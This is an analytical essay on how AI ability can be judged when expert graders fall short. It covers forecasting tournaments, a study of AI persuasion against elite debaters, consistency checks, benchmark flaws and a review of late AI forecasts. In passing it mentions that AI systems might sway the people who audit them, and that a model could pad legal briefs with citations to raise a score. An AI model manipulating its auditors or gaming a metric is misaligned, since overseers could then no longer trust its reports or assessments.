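A tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus in spring 2026 suggests that long reasoning, which AI companies have developed largely by training models on checkable problems, may also help with predicting events. Metaculus entered 65 of its own bots, which used essentially the same prompt but different AI models or settings. GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6 points with a high reasoning setting and 6.5 without it, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 8.9 with reasoning and 6.2 without. But the margins of error overlap, and GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before it answers, scored 6.8 with a specially tuned prompt. The comparison also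 doesn't test the effect of training directly, because it varies only how long a model reasons.

### Forecasting, where events decide who was right

Anyone can grade a prediction about next month's oil price by checking the price, so a forecaster can score better than the best human. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang developed the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four startups that had together raised more than $15 million.

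The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and all the questions resolved within about four months. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, an AI company that competes in the cup, calls such placings "more like exhibition results".

Metaculus also runs a more controlled test. A team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' predictions. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

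score = 100 × ln(b / p)

where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what actually happened. If the professionals gave it 60%, a score of −20 means that the bots gave it about 49%, and a score of −1.25 means about 59%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the scores so far.

| Season | Bots' average score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
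|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots almost caught up between mid-2025 and early 2026, and then hardly moved. No expert graded them, so a curve can appear to flatten at human level for reasons other than the graders' limits. If experts had done the grading, readers might have blamed them for the same pattern. Two seasons are too few to establish a plateau, and the significance figures for summer imply a margin of error of about six points either way.

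One reason may be that the future is only partly predictable. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and a perfect forecaster says 70% while an expert says 65%. A common penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). On average, the perfect forecaster's penalty is 0.2100 and the expert's is 0.2125. Luck affects the scores so much more than this difference in skill that the gap would reach twice its standard error only after about 1,300 such questions. The spring test had 99. An AI could therefore be better than every professional for years before a tournament of this size showed it.

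ForecastBench, a larger and continuously updated test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems became statistically indistinguishable from them in July 2026. On questions taken from prediction markets, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. The institute calls this parity, not a lead. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answered different questions later. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are being compared with a fixed human baseline. The company has a commercial interest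 in the answer, but the institute also says that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

Another weakness of the market questions is that forecasters see the current market price before they answer. Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten that price. At least 442 of them did worse than they would have by copying it. A system can therefore match the superforecasters on these questions by staying close to the price, without much insight of its own.

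Profits from betting would be stronger evidence, because a trader makes money only where the price is wrong. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in the market's history, and luck may explain much of such an extreme result among so many traders. FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, had earned a more ordinary 6% on $100,000 since June, but a few months of modest profit don't prove much either.

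Even if AI systems do pull ahead in forecasting, it isn't a clear example of a field without a checker, because developers can test a bot on past events. They can show it only the information available before the event, score its prediction at once, change its instructions and try again. By Wei's rule, progress in forecasting should therefore be fast.

It would also predict slower progress on questions whose answers are never known. A conditional question asks, for example, how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. If they lose, nobody can score the answer. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year before the article appeared, and AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts interviewed for the article thought AI was still behind the top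 superforecasters on conditional questions.

The institute is now using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, to test conditional and causal forecasts. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on as often as they like. This shows them how often each outcome follows, so they can grade a forecast against the true probability instead of waiting for a thousand separate events to average out the luck. These tests don't show whether a system that predicts Freeciv well can also predict the effects of a real policy.

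### Persuading people

Researchers can measure persuasion by asking people for their opinion before and after a conversation and seeing how far it moved, so nobody has to judge which argument was better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, did this for UK policy proposals, using text chats that typically lasted 14 minutes. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the change with that of a control group who chatted about something neutral.

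The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win a £1,000 prize.

| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
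| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier chats. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness improved so little that the change could have been due to chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

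In the last experiment, people could give real money to Save the Children. The AI was more than three times as effective at raising donations as professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. Donations are better evidence than ratings, since people may claim to agree to be polite. But the canvassers, like the AI, had to work in text, which may not suit people who are used to talking.

This is a case of models outperforming experts in a field that has no proof checker. Hackenburg and colleagues used general commercial models and told them to provide a lot of information. They did not train a model for the experiments, so the skill must have come from the companies' ordinary training, whatever that included.

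The AI's lead seems to come mainly from speed and volume. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held it to about the same length and speed as the debaters, its lead over the coached group fell from 4.1 points to zero. The forecaster who works with Preseen says AI's main advantage in his field is similar, since a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. In both fields, AI may be overtaking experts by doing more of what they already do. An expert with enough time could follow most of that work, unlike a proof or chess move whose merit she can't see.

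Hackenburg and colleagues also mention the risk that AI systems will sway the people who audit them. Their experiments measured how far opinions moved, not whether the arguments were true, so they can't show how large this risk is.

The opinion scale also has a ceiling, because someone who already rates a proposal at 95 can move up by only five points. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people whose initial agreement was at the 25th percentile, and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. The researchers think the ceiling may explain part of this difference. If so, tests on people who already agree would show little of a future model's improvement in persuasion.

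### When nobody records the outcome

In medicine, following up with patients can show whose diagnosis was right, as in Manheim's cancer example. Suppose a program and a panel of doctors read 10,000 scans and their readings differ on 100. Only the program reports cancer on 60 of those, and only the doctors do on the other 40. Graded against the doctors' readings, the program scores 99% and could score higher only by agreeing with them more often.

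Suppose the hospital follows all 100 patients, and cancer turns up in 30 of the 60 and 10 of the 40. The program was right about 60 of the disputed scans and the doctors about 40, so the program was the better reader. The other 9,900 scans can't favour either side. With so few disputed cases, chance could just about produce a lead this large, so a hospital would need a very large number of scans to detect a program slightly better than its doctors.

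The hospital would also have to follow up with patients whom only the program flagged. If it orders further tests only when its doctors are worried, the 30 cancers that only the program detected will stay out of the records until the patients have symptoms, and perhaps longer. Researchers who score the program against those records will count these correct detections as false alarms.

Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome that would have tested it. If doctors act on the program's warning and remove a growth early, the patient may never develop the illness, and the warning can look mistaken. Fluri and colleagues describe the same problem in law: a prediction that a suspect will commit another crime can't be tested if a judge sends the suspect to jail.

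For treatments, a hospital could get around this by randomly assigning patients to the program's plan or the doctors' plan and comparing how many recover. If the program's patients did better on average, that would be evidence for the program even if no doctor could explain its choices. The trial would not show which plan was right for any individual, since each patient receives only one.

### Finding mistakes without knowing the answer

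Even if the correct answers never become known, researchers can check whether a model contradicts itself. A consistency check uses a rule that the correct answers to several questions must satisfy. For example, the probability that Argentina wins the World Cup can't be higher than the probability that it gets past the group stage. If a model's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

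Fluri and colleagues rotated and mirrored chess positions that had no pawns and no castling, which doesn't change who should win. They tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine stronger than any human, which rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Its ratings of equivalent positions differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. When two ratings of equivalent positions are 0.5 apart, at least one must be off by 0.25 or more. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after Black made the move Leela recommended.

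Letting the engine search eight times as many positions before giving a rating made it stronger and cut the number of these failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Counting contradictions can therefore show improvement in a system that is already far better than its human testers. But the count depends on how thoroughly the testers search, since an automated search for bad cases found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

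Finding few inconsistencies doesn't prove that a system is good. An engine that rated every position as exactly equal would pass all of these chess tests and be useless. A doctor who consistently believed a false theory of disease would pass similar checks. Consistency checks can therefore refute a claim of near-perfect ability but can't confirm that a model has overtaken the experts.

The rules are also less certain outside games. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4 made forecasts in which sports records got worse over time, which is impossible, and that GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail after they added crimes to the suspect's record. Nearly everyone would call the bail decision a mistake, but the rule it breaks comes from people's views about justice, while the chess rule follows from the game. Both models are old, so these failures are weak evidence about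 current systems.

Consistency checks could be useful for conditional forecasts that nobody can score. Suppose a model estimates a 60% chance that the Democrats win, a 20% chance of a crash if they win, and a 10% chance of a crash if they lose. The overall chance of a crash should then be 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10% = 16%. If the model's direct estimate is 25%, a grader can tell before the election that at least one of these four estimates is wrong.

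### Benchmarks for work beyond the experts

The usual reasoning benchmark has short, text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that experts do better than AI. In a May 2026 article, Epoch AI recommends giving up at least one of these features. To measure ability beyond that of experts, it proposes unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check, as in its collection *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, and optimization tasks like those in AtCoder's heuristic contests.

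Both proposals help most in fields that already have good checkers. No program can tell whether one contract is better than another. A designer could count something instead, such as the relevant precedents a legal brief cites, but a model could then raise its score by adding citations that don't help the client. Wei's fourth property, that the result of the check should follow real quality, is hard to achieve in fields like law.

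For work that is hard to grade, Epoch AI suggests using the ways people already judge each other. An AI system could try to publish a law review article, win a short-story contest or receive a best-paper award at a machine-learning conference. These judges have more practice than people hired to grade a benchmark, and they compare entries with the best current human work. A prize would be good evidence that a system had reached the level of the human entrants, but it would not show how far above them the system was. Judges would also give nothing to a paper whose importance they failed to see.

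Later events can sometimes show that the graders were wrong. If courts adopt an argument from an article that several law reviews rejected, or other laboratories confirm a finding that a conference turned down, the rejection was probably a mistake. To find out how often this happens with AI work, someone would have to keep the rejected submissions and look at them again several years later.

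## Have forecasts been late, and were graders the reason?

Since 2021, forecasters have been late about AI more often than early, sometimes by years. Many of their largest errors were about proofs, program tests and company revenue. Expert opinion doesn't decide those outcomes, so graders are unlikely to have caused these errors.

In August 2021 a Berkeley research group paid forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. For June 2022, they expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of contest problems with short answers, and 57.1% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that the best systems scored 50.3% on MATH and about 68% on MMLU. The forecasters had not expected a MATH score above 50% until 2025. They slightly overestimated progress on a third benchmark, which tests whether a program can recognize images altered to fool it.

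The 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts were due. Until then the record on MATH had been about 7%, so the same forecast would have looked too high a day earlier. A year later the record was 69.6%, slightly below what Steinhardt himself had expected, according to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023).

A larger tournament in 2022 had 169 participants, made up of experts and superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers four of its AI questions: scores on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY, and gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts gave the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. The participants didn't distrust new technology in general, since they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and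 it cost $7.50.

### Five benchmarks, one year ahead

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest website asked 421 people to predict AI's best scores on five benchmarks by the end of that year. A program can grade all five. Most respondents worked or studied in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every job by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

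| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

Two forecasts were late, two were about right and one was early. Epoch AI suspects that many people forecasting Cybench scores relied on their sense that the test was hard instead of extending the trend, and that others expected companies not to publish high hacking scores.

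Faulty graders may partly explain why the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was early. Epoch AI doubts this, because other analyses put the share of flawed tasks at 5 to 10%, and models had together solved 87% of the tasks. But if correct repairs can't pass the tests that OpenAI's audit later found flawed, even a perfect programmer would score only about 84%, and could reach the forecast 88% only through luck or memorized repairs. The 87% suggests that models did pass some of those tests. Graders that reject good work can therefore make a forecast of a score look early, even though they make forecasts of ability late.

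The survey's FrontierMath forecast appears to be its most accurate, but Epoch AI later found faults in 42% of the benchmark's problems. If nearly all of those were marked wrong, the actual score of 40.7% corresponds to about 70% on a corrected version, so the faults hid about 30 points of ability. The forecasters would not necessarily have been late on a corrected version, because many of them had seen OpenAI's o3 score 24% on the old one. That score would have been about 41% with correct answers, and they would presumably have raised their forecasts to match.

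The correction matters more for forecasts that came due afterwards. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organization 80,000 Hours, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By September 2026 it had scored 94%, according to *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026). That would have been about 55% on the old version, so his 2026 forecast was too low either way. But no model could honestly have scored 97% on the old version, so his 2030 forecast was late only because Epoch AI repaired the benchmark.

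The survey's worst miss was on revenue, not tests. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

### The latest forecasts

In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium problems. Their median estimate was about 2054, according to Todd. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. Todd himself had estimated a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He notes that formal validation could take several years, but Lean has already accepted the proof.

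Prediction markets did badly on the Olympiad too. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* reports that the markets put the odds of an AI winning gold by the end of 2025 below 20% before OpenAI announced its result that July. The markets' criteria were slightly stricter than OpenAI's own test. Events with a 20% chance happen one time in five, so this case proves little by itself. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had put the chance of an AI winning gold in 2025 at only 2.3%, and the experts had put it at 8.6%.

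In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts to forecast the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon scored 33% on a set of problems from the third quarter of 2025, which counts towards the forecast. Taken literally, the forecast for 2030 was five years late.

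However, a reader pointed out that the set has only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and with so few problems, its underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 60%. The four next best models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2's lead over earlier models was smaller than the individual scores suggest. Todd gives 53% as the best score at the end of 2025, so sources agree on the direction of the error but not its size.

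In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to predict the longest tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, on METR's measure. The longest at that point was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). While the survey was still open, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

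The experts' median forecast implies one doubling about every seven months, which is METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019. A doubling every four months, which is closer to recent measurements, would have given a forecast of 6.4 hours, near Todd's prediction of 6 hours.

The experts were even more cautious about the longer run. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, but AI would reach that horizon in autumn 2027 even if horizons doubled only every seven months. So the experts expected METR's curve to flatten, rather than extending it at too slow a rate, although it had shown no sign of flattening.

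Predictions about AI forecasting followed a similar pattern. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* quotes Nate Silver's guess that AI would match the best human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, and Tyler Cowen's guess of one to two years. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), people who extrapolated the trend on the institute's own benchmark had long expected parity in 2026 or 2027. In July 2026, the institute announced that AI had probably reached it. Silver's guess was many years too late, while the extrapolations were about right.

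### Forecasts that came out early

The best-known forecast that put progress too early is the AI 2027 scenario from April 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a development the scenario places a year away would take about 18 months. Giving every prediction equal weight raises the estimate to 75%, but nearly half of those predictions concern computing power.

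The scenario predicted some things too early and others too late. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it was 74.5%. It predicted that the leading company's annualized revenue would be $18 billion at the end of the year, and OpenAI had about $20 billion. For September 2026 it predicted $38 billion, while Todd puts Anthropic's revenue at around $65 billion.

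The scenario was also too early on how much AI speeds up AI research, mainly because its authors, as they later decided, had overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said this arguably makes the grade too harsh.

By August 2026, AI Futures Project put the pace of progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Progress may have caught up a little, but the project had also dropped some older predictions from the comparison, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which the scenario had done badly.

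It's unclear how far AI 2027 should count as a forecast. Co-author Eli Lifland said on the podcast AXRP that its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing (AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026)). Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, at least two years later than in the scenario, and he now thinks 2030 looks about right.

Naam grades the original scenario much more harshly than its authors do. He estimates that it overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can handle by a factor of more than 100. That is about seven doublings, which would take over two years if each took four months. The two grades measure different things, since the authors compare the scenario with benchmark results and revenue, among other indicators, while Naam uses companies' data on their own research.

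A forecast for an exam with an expert-written answer key was also too early. An anonymous account predicted 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, but the best score that *2025 in AI predictions* found was 37.2%. Errors in the key could explain that gap only if about half of its answers were wrong, so the forecaster was more likely too optimistic.

Longer-run forecasts have moved in both directions. The AI 2027 team pushed its dates back during 2025. Then in April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 for when a company would rather lay off its software engineers than give up AI coding tools. One reason was METR's revised measurement of time horizons, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's panel still gave 2050 as the date when AI would outperform most professionals at nearly all desk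 work. But panellists who had also been asked nine months earlier about AI's effect on society by 2040 now expected a somewhat larger effect.

### Late forecasts, sorted by grader

If grader ceilings make forecasts late, forecasts about expert-graded targets should be later than forecasts about checkable ones.

| What decides the outcome | Late | About right | Early |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof checker, program, event or company accounts | Famous open problem; LiveCodeBench Pro; Cybench; OSWorld; revenue; Silver on AI forecasters | RE-Bench; trend for AI forecasters | SWE-bench Verified |
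| A human-written answer key | MATH; MMLU; QuALITY; Todd on FrontierMath | Survey on FrontierMath | Humanity's Last Exam; altered images |
| People's judgement | Olympiad gold | | |

The late forecasts don't cluster where they would if graders' limits were the cause. Human judges graded the Olympiad, but they had no trouble recognizing correct solutions, so their limits can't have caused the surprise. This division of the forecasts is rough, because a MATH answer is much easier to verify than a judgement about a text. It also leaves out METR's 80% horizon, because the year-end forecast for it hasn't come due.

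Different people made these forecasts, and some were more cautious than others, so one person's predictions across several fields allow a fairer comparison. In January 2026 the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted what AI could do by the end of the year in mathematics, video, logistics and games. For each field she chose an easier task, which she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her scores as of August.

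AI progress in mathematics was well ahead of her predictions. AI had solved the hardest Olympiad problem, and computers had verified AI results on more than a dozen open questions. Progress in games was a bit ahead, and progress in video and logistics was roughly on track. She had found no AI-made four-minute film with a coherent plot, and no AI that had organized a wedding from start to finish.

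So Cotra's forecasts were later for the checkable field than for the others, again the opposite of what the argument about graders implies. But a grader ceiling can't affect tasks that AI still does worse than ordinary people, and a non-expert can notice that a wedding didn't happen or that a film makes no sense. The pattern fits Wei's rule that AI learns fastest where answers are easy to check, though Cotra says she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify.

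Her hardest mathematics task was to write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish, and she gave AI a 20% chance of doing it. The theorems seemed good enough, but several people told her that AI couldn't explain them well enough to write the paper. Judged on the proofs alone, AI had beaten her forecast by August, but by December it may still not have written a paper that a referee would accept. A referee who rejected a sound proof because he couldn't follow it would make her forecast look more accurate than it was.

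This is a general problem with expert-graded targets, because the same graders decide when a forecast has come true. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to score 80% in 2027. Its work deserves that score in 2026, but the graders never award more than 70%. The forecast is then counted as too early, although it was a year too late. The more progress graders hide, the earlier such forecasts look, so counting late and early forecasts can't reveal the hidden progress.

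A better test would compare forecasts based on expert-graded scores with an event that no expert has to judge. The 2054 estimate comes closest, though nobody knows how many of the researchers who made it had looked at FrontierMath. The best score on FrontierMath was about 2% at the time, at least until o3 appeared that month. Even with 42% of the problems faulty, the score on a sound version would have been only about 3.4%, so errors in the answer key can't have hidden enough progress to make the estimate 28 years too late.

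The sample is too small and uneven to settle whether grader ceilings ever make forecasts late. It contains fewer than twenty forecasts, and the same few sudden advances in reasoning and mathematics proved many of them wrong. None of the forecasts covers diagnosis, treatment or legal work, where hidden progress is most plausible. The sample shows that forecasts can be years late for reasons unrelated to graders, so a late forecast in one of those fields wouldn't be good evidence of a grader ceiling.

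### What the forecasters blame

Todd attributes his errors mainly to his choice of trend. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often assumed a pace halfway between the old one and the new one, but the faster pace continued. He had also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

He also mistakenly treated percentage points as equal steps. Todd says a rise from 2% to 4% is as large an advance as one from 10% to 20%, which is nearly right on the S-shaped curve that relates ability to scores. Suppose a model's score rises from 2% to 4% in a year. A forecaster who adds two points a year will predict 10% three years later, but if ability keeps rising at the same rate, the score will be about 26%. A forecast can therefore be very late even if every grader is perfect and scores are rising faster each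 year.

New training methods surprised other forecasters. The Decoder reports that traders in the markets seemed to assume a model would need special training on Olympiad proofs, with expert feedback at every step, but OpenAI said it had used a general reasoning model. Steinhardt attributes most of the progress on MMLU up to 2023 to larger models trained on more data, and thinks he slightly underestimated how much that would help.

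None of these forecasters cites a levelling-off in human grades as a reason for predicting a late date. AI 2027 explains the adjustments to its model's dates, and its reasons for later dates include possible mistakes in the model and a shortage of training data. Cal Newport did argue from users' disappointment with GPT-5 that progress had slowed, but he gave no date that could turn out to be late.

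The mathematician Terence Tao came closest to making a late forecast because of a shortage of human graders. In June 2025 he thought Olympiad problems were too hard for AI to solve in real time. Speaking about training, he said of the long proofs involved that "you can't hire enough humans to grade those." A month later OpenAI announced a gold-medal score at the Olympiad. Tao was right that human grading is scarce, but OpenAI had found a way to train the model with less of it.

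The AI 2027 forecasters now rely partly on human judgement, and they worry that it is too generous. In the model they trust most, they estimate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and extrapolate its growth. Much of the evidence is programmers' own estimates. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic staff put the speed-up at about fourfold on average. Kokotajlo suspects that they exaggerate and uses twofold, partly because a METR study had measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR itself considers that too low.

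Kokotajlo expects the gain from AI, meaning the speed-up minus one, to double every five months. According to AI Futures Project, companies would no longer need human programmers at a speed-up of about 20. If the speed-up today is twofold, reaching 20 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which leads to spring 2028. If it is actually 1.2, reaching 20 takes 33 months, and the forecast date is a year too early because programmers overrated their tools.
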